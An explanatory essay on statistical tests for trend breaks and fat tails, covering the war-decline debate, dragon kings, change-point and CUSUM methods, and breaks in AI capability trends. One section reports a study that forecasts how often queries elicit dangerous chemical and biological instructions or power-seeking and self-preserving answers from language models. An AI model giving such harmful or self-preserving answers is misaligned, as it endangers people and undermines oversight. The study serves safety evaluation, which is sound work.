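The dispute over whether war has declined is the best-documented case of a choice between a structural break and a stable process with a fat tail. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence had fallen over the centuries. His main evidence on war was the "long peace", the absence since 1945 of conflicts on the scale of the World Wars. Pinker knew about the fat tail and wrote, in a passage quoted by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel in *After the Hemoclysm*, that a war killing 100 million people was extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely".

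Cirillo and Taleb replied that the long peace was too short to be evidence for or against a structural change in violence. If conflicts with more than 5 million casualties occur at random, 93 years apart on average, the chance of a gap of at least 60 years is e^(−60/93), or 52%. The historical record contains large errors, but the estimated shape of the tail barely changed when they drew each conflict's casualties at random from between the lowest and highest published figures.

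Their estimate also shows why quiet periods are misleading. A shape parameter of 1.5 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist. After correcting for that limit, they estimated that the mean size of a large conflict is about twice the mean in the data. Most samples from such a distribution miss the rare events that account for much of the mean, so past data tend to understate the risk.

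*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) recounts Spagat and Pinker's objection that it was a mistake to conclude nothing had changed without directly comparing the periods before and after the Second World War. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset made such a comparison. His *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) uses 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. His follow-up chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), defines a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 such wars in the 117 years to 1939 and 5 in the next 64.

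To simulate an unchanged process, Clauset kept the actual starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole record. In 62% of these simulated histories, five or fewer large wars occurred over a stretch of 64 years or more. He then extended the simulations into the future, continuing the postwar pattern of one large war every 12.8 years. That pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant.

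Clauset's 62% is the probability of a lull like the postwar one anywhere in the 181 years. The probability is lower for the years after 1939 alone. If large wars had continued at their previous average rate of one every 6.2 years, we would expect about ten in 64 years, and with Poisson timing (a constant chance each year) the probability of five or fewer is 5%. With the average rate for the whole record, postwar years included, it is 15%. The 5% would be appropriate for someone who had named 1939 as a possible break in advance, though it is probably too low, because the earlier period ended with an exceptionally violent quarter-century. The 62% is more appropriate for a theory that people formed after noticing the lull.

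Clauset's result limits how much the risk of big wars could have changed, but it does not rule out a change. He also told Nautilus that the stable process cannot extend back through all of human history. It would produce a war with a billion battle deaths after a median wait of 1,339 years, and no such war has happened. The process must therefore have changed at some point, even if it did not change in the past two centuries.

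Several later studies do find a break. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) modelled the full distribution of battle deaths, including the smaller wars, and found that the most likely date was 1950. Hjort told the University of Oslo's research magazine Apollon that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. Fagan and colleagues did not fix the number or dates of the breaks beforehand, and found changes around 1910 and 1950 and possible ones in the 1830s and 1994. They first tried existing methods on simulated fat-tailed data with exactly one change, and most failed to report one. They therefore trusted a break in the real data most when two versions of their method agreed on it.

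Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure war. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds little evidence of a decline in raw battle deaths, but does find one after the Second World War when it divides deaths by world population. Supporters of this adjustment say it measures an ordinary person's risk. Clauset replies that population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always creates an apparent decline, even if the process that produces wars hasn't changed.

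The choice of wars matters too. Clauset's dataset includes 19th-century wars only if Britain or France recognised the belligerents as states, which leaves out much colonial violence. Spagat and colleagues used a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. At the pre-1950 rate of 1.34 a year, there should have been about 82 wars from 1951 to 2011, but there were 49. The probability of so few is below 0.0001, but it rises to 0.07 if the baseline is only 1900 to 1950.

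For wars above the median size of 4,178 deaths, the corresponding probability with the longer baseline was about 0.03. For much larger wars, the results were usually not significant, but the test had little power at those sizes. Even at the median, it would miss a real 30% slowdown more than half the time. These results are compatible with Clauset's. Wars in general have probably become less frequent since 1950, but there is too little evidence on the very largest wars to show whether their risk has changed.

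Newer work has not ended the argument. In *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo maintained that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically. *Pi-Change* (2026) tentatively favors a long peace, but its analysis started with 1914 and 1939 as likely dates for a break. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) supplements the battle deaths with the changing frequency of anti-war words, as Pinker suggested. The word frequencies add useful data only if they and the deaths changed at the same time for the same underlying reason.

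Tests that used only the most extreme wars had little chance of finding a change, while tests that used wars of every size had a much better chance. Likewise, AI forecasters may be able to detect a change in the rate of progress from ordinary model releases before it appears in record results.

### Dragon kings

An extreme event can have explanations other than a stable fat-tailed process or a lasting break. The physicist Didier Sornette gave the name "dragon kings" to events too large even for the fat tail that fits the rest of the data, because a different mechanism produced them. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) presents examples from six systems. In financial markets, for instance, a fall in prices can force investors to sell, which lowers prices further. Such feedback may operate only occasionally, but it can make a few crashes much larger than the pattern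 of ordinary losses suggests.

*Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions* (2011) proposes two tests that work even on a single suspect event. The U-test fits a tail to the data and calculates how unlikely each of the largest values is under it. The DK-test measures the gaps between neighbouring values on a log scale, multiplies each gap by its rank from the top, and compares the results. If the tail is a power law, these weighted gaps all have the same average size, so an unusually wide gap below the largest value suggests that value is a dragon king.

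If the shape ξ of a power-law tail is known, the chance that the largest value is at least r times the second largest is r^(−1/ξ). With ξ = 1/3, a tenfold lead has a probability of 0.1%. If a forecaster has only 20 values in the tail and must estimate that shape from the other gaps, the probability is 0.3%. With the shape of 1.5 that Cirillo and Taleb found for wars, it is 22%, so a war ten times as deadly as any before it would not need a special explanation.

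Researchers disagree about how common dragon kings are. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) lists evidence from extreme weather, financial losses and epileptic seizures, but notes that the case for earthquakes is still disputed. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, are optimistic about the tests but call the field delicate and difficult, partly because data are scarce. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, propose another test because a large outlier may be just a deviation expected in any random sample.

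A forecaster could not tell from a significant test result whether the trend had broken, because the test compares only sizes. For example, a market crash can come from unusual feedback without changing the later rate of return, while nuclear weapons permanently changed the power of explosives.

### A use in AI: forecasting rare behaviour

Extreme value theory works better in AI when researchers can collect thousands of measurements from one unchanging system. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses it to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. A developer might try a few thousand queries before releasing a model that will answer billions. Even if none of the test answers is harmful, the developer needs to know how likely a harmful one is among those billions.

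The researchers measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced a harmless answer once might produce a harmful one once in a thousand attempts, so this probability is useful even when no harmful answer has appeared. They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assumed that the scores had a Gumbel-type tail, the case ξ = 0. The highest scores should then rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it.

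On the original scale, each tenfold increase in queries therefore multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in a thousand has a probability of one in ten thousand. The factor is then 2/3, so the forecast is 0.2% for the worst query in ten thousand and 1.7% for the worst in a hundred thousand.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made predictions from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal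 distribution to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here because they make a model look safer than it is.

Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful text, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword from the harmful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also tested whether any of 100,000 sets of background instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the worst-case probability had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

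The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from the same pool, and their largest forecasts covered only about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Real attackers change their queries when they learn what works, and users find new uses for models. Either change could make harmful answers more common than forecast, even if the fitted tail was right for the test queries. Retraining the model would also change the elicitation probabilities, so the developer would have to remeasure them.

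## How do statistical tests locate a break after the event?

The usual method is to fit the record twice, once with a single trend line and once with separate lines before and after a possible break. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, even if nothing has changed, so a forecaster has to work out how much of the improvement could come from noise. The tests below apply to a finished record, but watching for a break as results arrive requires different thresholds.

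### A date chosen in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. Let S₁ be the sum of squared gaps between the results and a single line, and S₂ the same sum for two lines. Then:

F = ((S₁ − S₂)/k) / (S₂/(n − 2k))

Here n is the number of results, and k = 2 is the number of coefficients in each line (level and slope). The top of the fraction is the improvement per extra coefficient, and the bottom estimates the variance of the noise.

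Suppose a forecaster has 12 results. The single line leaves a squared error of 40, and two lines, split after the sixth result, leave 18. F is then (22/2) / (18/8), or about 4.9. If the trend never changed and the noise is normal, independent and equally large throughout, F exceeds 4.5 only 5% of the time and reaches 4.9 only 4.1% of the time. A forecaster testing at the 5% level would therefore declare a break.

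A high F does not show whether the level, the slope or both changed, because the two lines can differ in either. Smooth acceleration can also give a high F, because two lines fit an upward curve better than one does.

The 4.1% is correct only if the forecaster chose the date without looking at the results. Even then, Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* that a significant result may come from a change at another date. For example, a test at the date of a famous product launch could be significant even if progress sped up six months later.

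One safeguard is to run the same test on dates when nothing special happened. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, ran this check on the relationship between AI patent publications and Google searches about AI. They split the data at each month of 2022 and measured how much each split improved the fit. The largest improvement came from splitting at February, which contained none of their four milestones. The month of ChatGPT's launch ranked 11th out of 12.

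### Searching for the date

Forecasters usually pick a date because the chart seems to bend there. Richard Quandt suggested in 1960 that they should instead try every possible date and keep the one with the strongest evidence for a break. The largest F from such a search is called sup-F. In the example, seven dates leave at least three results on each side:

| Last result before the break | Squared error of the two lines | F |
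|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 32 | 1.0 |
| 4th | 28 | 1.7 |
| 5th | 22 | 3.3 |
| 6th | 18 | 4.9 |
| 7th | 20 | 4.0 |
| 8th | 26 | 2.2 |
| 9th | 31 | 1.2 |

If the trend had not changed, the test statistic at each date would have a 4.1% chance of reaching 4.9. If the seven tests were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 25%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, which lowers the chance to a little under 20%, still far too high to declare a break.

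In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out the distribution of the largest value for long series. For two coefficients, with the first and last 15% of the record excluded from the search, his 5% threshold corresponds to an F of about 5.9, and the example falls below it. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, corrected the table's values for eight coefficients, which does not affect the threshold used here.

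A threshold of 5.9 is still too lenient for 12 results on a trend line. With normal, independent noise, the largest F in the search would exceed it about 13% of the time, and the correct 5% threshold is just under 9. One reason is that fitting two lines takes four coefficients, which leaves only eight degrees of freedom to estimate the noise, so large values of F are more common than in a long series. Andrews' table also assumes that the explanatory variables do not trend, but in a trend line the explanatory variable is time.

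A forecaster can avoid these problems by simulating the threshold. In the version that Boldea and Hall describe, the forecaster fits a single line, multiplies each residual (the gap between a result and the line) by +1 or −1 at random, and adds it back to the line at its original date. This creates an artificial record with no break and about the same noise as the real one. The forecaster repeats the search on, say, 1,000 such records and sets the threshold at the value that 5% of the maxima exceed. This is a bootstrap, a method that generates artificial data from the real sample. Boldea and Hall recommend always using one, even if a published table exists, because bootstrap thresholds have been more accurate in small samples.

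Keeping each residual at its own date preserves any change in the size of the noise, which could otherwise look like a change in the trend. However, the random signs remove any correlation between one residual and the next, and the proofs behind this bootstrap assume there was none.

The search also estimates the date of the break, but often imprecisely. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) explains that a longer record does not make the estimated date converge on the true one, but only shrinks the error as a fraction of the record. Results from years before or after a break help to estimate the two lines, but only results close to the break can pinpoint where one line gave way to the other. The larger the change is compared with the noise, the more precise the estimated date.

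When a break is small, the most common method for computing a confidence interval for its date produces intervals that contain the true date less often than their stated confidence level implies. Elliott and Müller's method comes closer to the stated level, but its intervals can be so wide that they cover the entire record.

### More than one break

A series may have changed more than once. Bai and Perron's method, published in 1998, finds the set of dates that gives the smallest total squared error for a given number of breaks. A computer can fit a line to each possible segment once and then find the best way to join segments into a full record. For a long series, this is much faster than trying every combination of dates, because there are far fewer segments than combinations. Twelve results contain at most 78 segments.

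The forecaster then has to decide how many breaks to accept. Bai and Perron's procedure tests no breaks against one, then one against two, and so on until an additional break is not significant. Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% threshold for each of up to five tests, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

Testing for one break, then two, and so on can stop too early. If progress is slow, then fast, then slow again, a single break may improve the fit very little, and the procedure would end before trying two. Casini and Perron therefore recommend starting with a test of no breaks against any number up to a maximum, usually five. They also report that finding breaks one at a time, and fixing each date before looking for the next, can give the wrong dates when the breaks are in a linear trend. It's safer to estimate all the dates together.

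The method assumes that changes are abrupt and that each segment contains a minimum share of the data, often 15%. With that minimum, a series of 17 AI models would need at least three models per segment, so the method could find no more than four breaks. It could not detect a change that affected only the last two models.

### Choosing a model with a penalty

Another approach is to compare all the candidate models at once and penalise each for its complexity. The most common penalty comes from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

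BIC = n × ln(S/n) + p × ln(n)

BIC combines a model's squared error, S, with its number of parameters, p, and the model with the lowest BIC is preferred. Forecasters often use BIC with segmented regression, in which the two lines must meet at the breakpoint. This allows a change in slope but no shift in level, and it needs one coefficient fewer than two separate lines.

The date of the break is also a parameter, but it is unclear how heavily to penalise it. Searching over dates gives a model more freedom to fit noise than adding an ordinary coefficient does. Kurozumi and Tuvaandorj, whose work Boldea and Hall review, derived a penalty three times as large for a date as for a coefficient. The table applies both penalties to the example, assuming that the best pair of joined lines has a squared error of 20.

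| Model | Squared error | BIC, date counted once | BIC, date counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 40 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Two joined lines | 20 | 16.1 | 21.0 |
| Two separate lines | 18 | 17.3 | 22.3 |

Both models with a break score better than the single line under the ordinary penalty, but the single line scores best under the heavier one. Boldea and Hall are surprised that researchers don't use the heavier penalties more often, since these penalties worked better than sequential tests in simulations with correlated noise. But the derivation assumes moderate breaks, and 12 results are very few for any such formula. When Epoch AI compares different curves for the ECI, the result could also depend on how it penalises a break date found by searching.

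BIC selects a date but gives no interval for it. It also gives no probability that a break happened, unless the forecaster adds a prior.

### Adding a prior

In a Bayesian comparison, the forecaster decides before seeing the data how likely a break is and, if there is one, how likely each date is. The evidence for a break is then an average over all the dates, so dates that fit badly dilute the evidence from the best one. This averaging accounts for the search across dates without a special threshold.

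BIC provides a rough way to do the calculation. For each date, the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favour a break at that date over no break, is approximately:

(40/S₂)⁶ / 12

The exponent of six is half the number of results, and dividing by 12 penalizes the two extra coefficients. The Bayes factor is 10 at the best date but averages only 3 over all seven dates. A Bayes factor of 3 raises the probability of a break from 5% to 14%, from 20% to 43%, or from 50% to 75%, depending on the prior. The forecaster who fixed the date in advance had declared a break from the same data.

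The calculation also shows how uncertain the date is. If there was a break and every date was equally likely beforehand, the probability that it came after the sixth result is 48%. It is 26% for the seventh, 14% for the fifth and 12% for the other four together.

These figures also depend on how large a slope change is assumed to be plausible. BIC implies a prior on the size of the change that carries about as much information as a single result. A forecaster who considered much larger changes plausible would get a smaller Bayes factor for a break, because most of those changes would fit the data badly. Like the Chow test, the calculation also assumes that each deviation is independent of the one before.

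### Broken trends and random walks

In 1989 Pierre Perron showed that a break can make a stable trend look like a random walk. Economists had tested long American series, such as output and wages, and usually could not reject the random walk. Perron allowed for a drop in level after the 1929 crash and a lower slope after the 1973 oil shock. For most of the series, he could then reject the random walk in favour of a stable trend with a single break, and ordinary fluctuations around that trend were temporary.

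Suppose a series with no noise rises by 2 points a period for ten periods and then by 4 points a period for ten more. The best single line lies below the series at both ends and above it in the middle. Each deviation from the line is therefore close to the one before it, and the correlation between neighbouring deviations is 0.83. The deviations look like lasting shocks, although the series has had no shocks.

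A forecaster who makes this mistake will use error bars that are far too wide at long range. A later departure from the trend would then seem unremarkable even if it were strong evidence of a second break.

Perron chose his break dates from history and treated them as known. Zivot and Andrews (1992) objected that he had picked 1929 and 1973 because he knew what the data looked like. When they searched the data for the break date instead, and raised the threshold for rejecting a random walk to account for the search, the evidence against a random walk weakened for many of the series. In *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, Hansen (2001) lists tests that distinguish random walks from broken trends as one of the field's three major innovations of the previous fifteen years.

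Tests can also find breaks that never happened. When noise is correlated, good results tend to cluster, and a second trend line can fit the cluster. If each deviation from the trend carries over 50% of the previous one, the Chow statistic in a long series is about three times as large as it would be with independent noise. A test at a date fixed in advance, with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, would then give a false alarm about 37% of the time. Searching over dates would raise that rate further. If the deviations follow a random walk, the rate approaches 100% as the series gets longer.

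Statisticians can correct for correlation by estimating it, but Casini and Perron warn that the corrected tests can still give too many false alarms when the correlation is strong. They also describe tests for a change in trend that work whether the noise fades or follows a random walk. One of these tests fits trend lines to the results themselves, which suits noise that fades, and also compares the average gain per period before and after the break, which suits a random walk. The data determine how much weight each calculation gets.

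These tests are most useful for series with many observations. If a series has only a dozen AI models, the forecaster should check whether the test still finds the break under both assumptions.

### TasteVal: a break across 17 models

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) applies these methods to AI data. It presents a benchmark that measures how well AI models choose and interpret experiments, a skill researchers call experimental taste. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a small language model. The model under test proposes experiments, and a separate AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code and reports the results. Each run has a budget of 40 hours on one graphics chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the baseline.

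The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much computing time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert took the full 40 hours to reach their final score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Scores of very weak and very strong models are hard to compare directly with a human's, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare those models with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5.0 and then convert the result. The multiplier is 0.03 for GPT-4 and 2.30 for Claude Opus 5.5, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37 for the latter.

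Researchers fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the multiplier for 17 models that were at the frontier when they came out. They tested for a break at every release date with at least three models on each side. The largest F-statistic, called the sup-F, was 26.5, for 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before that date and has doubled every 3 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

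The speedup in experimental taste could just reflect faster progress in general capability from late 2025. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the search with each model's ECI score in place of its release date. They again found the break at GPT-5.2, with the multiplier doubling every 15.7 ECI points before it and every 4.6 points after it. This suggests that a given gain in general capability now brings a larger gain in experimental taste, not that general capability itself sped up.

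The sup-F in this second search was 14.5. Using two lines instead of one raised the share of variation explained from 85% to 95%, so the unexplained share fell by about two-thirds. To estimate how often a sup-F this large would occur without a break, Jaffe and Sherburn created 3,000 artificial series from the residuals of the single line and ran the full search on each. About nine of the 3,000 reached 14.5, giving a p-value of 0.003. This p-value accounts for both the search and the small sample, so it is much better evidence than a Chow test at a date picked from the chart.

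But resampling residuals independently would remove any correlation between successive models, such as models from one developer. If the noise is correlated, 0.003 is too low. The scores since the break are somewhat reassuring because they move up and down from one model to the next. For example, Opus 4.6 has a multiplier of 0.40, GPT-5.4 has 0.21 and Opus 4.7 has 0.50. However, these models come from two developers, and a slow drift could easily go unnoticed in eleven results.

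There is less evidence about the trend before GPT-5.2, all of which comes from six models spread over two and a half years. The 95% interval for their doubling time runs from 6.6 to 54 months, so the ratio of the slopes before and after the break is very uncertain, even though a single straight line clearly fits badly.

The date of the break is also uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and repeated the search over release dates each time. GPT-5.2 was the breakpoint in 48% of these samples and GPT-5.4 in 20%. Treating the December date as known would have narrowed their reported interval for the new doubling time from 1.7 to 5.0 months to 2.3 to 4.8 months. The evidence for a break also depends somewhat on the latest results. Without the two newest models, the break was significant in 82% of samples, compared with at least 91% in their other checks.

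The performance multiplier, a different measure from the same runs, shows no significant break. It compares the final scores of the model and the expert, however long each took, and it doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Its largest F was 7.2, also at GPT-5.2. For a date fixed in advance, the standard F distribution would give a p-value of 0.8%, but the bootstrap gave 12%, largely because the search covered about a dozen dates. With so few models, 12% does not rule out a break. Still, the clear evidence of acceleration is in how quickly models reach a given score, and that acceleration may not extend to the quality of their final results.

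Jaffe and Sherburn also put their new rate into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will surpass humans at all cognitive work. The version they used assumed that experimental taste doubled about every 8 ECI points. Replacing 8 with 4.6 moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. The 95% interval for the new rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes the original 8. The 17 models are good evidence that the old line no longer fits, but not yet enough to show that the AI Futures Model's assumption was wrong.

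## How soon can a change be recognised while it is under way?

Jaffe and Sherburn published their evidence ten months after the break they found. To recognise a break sooner, a forecaster has to check the series whenever a new result arrives, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the forecaster ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate after each of 20 new results, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% if the tests were independent.

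Sequential detection is the branch of statistics that deals with recognising a change while it is under way. Its methods balance false alarms against detection delay, the time between a break and its recognition.

### Six months or eight years

Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and developers release a new model every two months, so each model gains 2.5 points on average. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The rate then doubles to 30 points a year, or 5 points per model. In the best case, the forecaster knows the old trend line exactly and chose the right date to test in advance. They declare a break when the estimated extra gain per model is three standard deviations above zero.

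The delay depends on the noise model. If d is the extra gain per model, σ the noise and n the number of models since the change, the evidence after n models averages this many standard deviations:

fixed line: (d/σ) × √(1² + 2² + … + n²)

random walk with drift: (d/σ) × √n

Reaching three standard deviations requires the sum under the root to be at least (3σ/d)². For the doubling, d is 2.5, so the sum must reach 5.76. With a fixed line, the sum is 1 + 4 = 5 after two models, just short, and 14 after three, so the forecaster needs six months. With a random walk, each model adds only 1, so the forecaster needs six models, which takes a full year.

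Suppose the rate rises only from 15 to 20 points a year. The extra gain per model is 0.83 points and the target is 51.8. Five models are enough under the fixed-line model, but it takes 52 under the random walk, or more than eight years of releases.

The noise model matters so much because it determines how quickly a change stands out from the noise. With a fixed line, the results after the doubling are 2.5, 5 and then 7.5 points from the old line, while the standard deviation of the noise stays at 2 points. Under a random walk, shocks accumulate, so a gap of 7.5 points after three models is weaker evidence of a change (the sum of three shocks has a standard deviation of 3.5 points). Each result adds information only through its gain over the previous model, and the extra 2.5 points in that gain stays the same size relative to the noise. Cutting the extra gain to a third therefore multiplies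 the delay by nine under a random walk, but only by about two with a fixed line.

Real delays are longer than in the best case, partly because nobody knows the old trend exactly. The table compares the best-case delay with the delay for a forecaster who estimates the old trend from the 12 results before the change.

| Points a year | Fixed line, known | Fixed line, estimated | Random walk, known | Random walk, estimated |
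|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 30 | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 26 months |
| 15 to 20 | 10 months | 20 months | 8 years 8 months | never |

The last entry is "never" because 12 results give only 11 gains, too few to estimate the old rate precisely. However many new models arrive, the average evidence for a faster rate levels off at about 1.4 standard deviations. The other delays are averages, and the actual delay can be longer by chance. In three of the four cases with a known trend, the forecaster has only about a 50% chance of meeting the standard by the time shown.

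Recognising a change also takes longer in practice because someone has to test a new model on enough benchmarks before it can count as evidence, and because developers release models at irregular intervals. The largest unrealistic assumption is that the forecaster knew which date to test for a break.

### Page's running total

In 1954, while working on problems in quality control, the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which can detect a change when its date is unknown. To watch for a doubling of the average gain in the random-walk example, the forecaster takes each model's gain and subtracts 3.75, the midpoint between the old average of 2.5 and the suspected new one of 5. They add the difference to a running total and reset the total to zero whenever it goes negative. If the total reaches a threshold, they declare a break.

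In the illustration below, the rate doubles after the third model.

| Model | Gain | Gain minus 3.75 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −1.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | +0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −2.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.5 | +1.75 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 3.5 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 6.5 | +2.75 | 4.25 |
| 7 | 5.0 | +1.25 | 5.50 |
| 8 | 6.0 | +2.25 | 7.75 |

With a threshold of 4 points, the forecaster declares a break at the sixth model, six months after the change. With a threshold of 7.5, they declare it at the eighth. No single gain is very unusual, since even the largest, 6.5, is only two standard deviations above the old average. The last reset, at the third model, is also an estimate of when the change happened.

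The reset matters because the total loses 1.25 points per model on average while the old rate continues. Without the reset, the total would be around −25 after 20 models at the old rate, and getting back to zero would take about another 20 models at the new rate.

Subtracting the midpoint is a special case of a general procedure that *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) sets out. The forecaster divides the probability of the new result if the change has happened by its probability if it has not, then adds the logarithm of this likelihood ratio. When the noise is normal and the change is in the average, this logarithm is proportional to the result's distance from the midpoint.

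### What fewer false alarms cost

The choice of threshold depends on how often the forecaster can tolerate a false alarm. In the example, if the rate never changes, a threshold of 4 points gives a false alarm about once every ten years on average, and a threshold of 7.5 points gives one about once a century.

In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out how much delay a lower false alarm rate costs. He considered every possible rule whose average time to a false alarm is at least γ observations, and looked for the one with the shortest average delay in the worst case. When γ is large, the shortest delay possible is approximately:

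log γ / I

Here log is the natural logarithm and I is the Kullback–Leibler information, the average amount that one observation after the change adds to the log-likelihood ratio. When the mean of normally distributed noise changes by d, I = d²/(2σ²). Page's procedure achieves this delay, and in 1986 George Moustakides proved that the procedure is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for any γ, not only large ones. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) notes that the rival Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is optimal by a different measure, the average delay in detecting a change that comes after a long period of monitoring.

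Because the delay grows logarithmically, making false alarms ten times rarer adds a fixed number of observations to the delay instead of multiplying it by ten. That number is larger when I is smaller. For the doubling, I is 0.78 per model, so the extra delay is about three models, or six months. For the rise from 15 to 20, I is only 0.087, and the extra delay approaches 27 models, or more than four years.

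The next table gives average delays in the random-walk example for a forecaster who knows the old rate and has tuned the procedure to the true size of the change. The delays come from a standard approximation that is more accurate than Lorden's formula when γ is small.

| Average time to a false alarm | Delay, 15 to 30 points a year | Delay, 15 to 20 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8 months | 2.4 years |
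| 100 years | 13 months | 5.9 years |
| 1,000 years | 19 months | 10 years |

If the noise were independent around a fixed line, these delays would be shorter and grow even more slowly with γ, because each result after the change would carry more information than the one before.

Page's procedure also requires the forecaster to choose in advance how large a change to look for. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) warns that a poor choice can make a change much harder to detect. Suppose the forecaster accepts one false alarm a century and sets the procedure for a doubling, but the rate rises only to 20. The average gain is 3.33 points, below the midpoint of 3.75, so the running total drifts down and only a chance run of high gains can set off the alarm. The average delay rises from about six years to nine. The opposite mistake adds less delay.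 A procedure set for the small change takes about 18 months to catch a doubling, compared with 13 months for one set for a doubling. Lorden's remedy was to test for every change above a minimum size.

If the forecaster has to estimate the old trend, the threshold should also rise over time. *Page's Sequential Procedure for Change-Point Detection in Time Series Regression* (2013) compares new results with a line fitted to past ones. A small error in that line pushes all later deviations in the same direction, and they add up in the running total. The procedure therefore raises the threshold with each new result to control the false alarm rate.

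### A running probability

A forecaster may want the probability that a trend has changed rather than an alarm. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) calculates the probability of each possible run length, the number of observations since the last change. Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu developed the same approach independently that year.

With each new observation, every possible run either grows by one or ends, resetting its length to zero. The forecaster chooses a hazard, the prior probability that a run will end at a given step, and then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the run lengths that predicted the new observation well and lower the others. The forecast of the next result averages the predictions made under each run length, weighted by their probabilities, so it shifts gradually as evidence of a change builds up.

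A simplified version that allows at most one change, to a known new rate, is enough for the eight gains in the CUSUM illustration. If the hazard is one in 60 per model, or about one change every ten years, the probability that the rate has doubled is 1% after the third model, 8% after the fifth, 36% after the sixth, 57% after the seventh and 85% after the eighth. An unchanged rate is therefore still more likely than a doubled one when the running total passes the lower threshold of 4 points. With a hazard of one in 600, the probability after the eighth model would be only 34%.

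*Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) points out that this method assumes independent observations from a single distribution between changes, so correlated noise can cause false alarms, just as it does in the Chow test.

### A test on simulated AI progress

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly benchmark data could reveal an acceleration in AI by creating artificial histories in which they knew whether and when the rate had changed. In their example settings, 600 models appeared over ten years, and capability rose in a straight line until the start of 2027, when the slope doubled. The difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. Capability varied around the trend with normally distributed noise of 0.05 units, about one month of progress at the rate they had estimated from real models. Each model took a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and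 they kept only scores within a range such as 5% to 95%.

They then estimated every model's capability from the scores alone, without using the true values. They fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models, estimating the date of the bend as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was more than twice the slope before it.

With moderate noise and every model accelerating, the method detected a twofold speedup within two to three months. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average when noise rose from half the baseline level to four times the baseline. It was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration mattered surprisingly little, and the method detected a fourfold speedup only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one.

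These delays are much shorter than most of those in the earlier example, mainly because the simulation has 60 models a year instead of six. The fixed-line formula, which assumes the line and date are known, also gives about two months with the same number of models and the same noise. But the simulation assumes that each model's noise around the line is independent. In real capability scores, part of the noise probably persists from model to model, which would make the delays longer.

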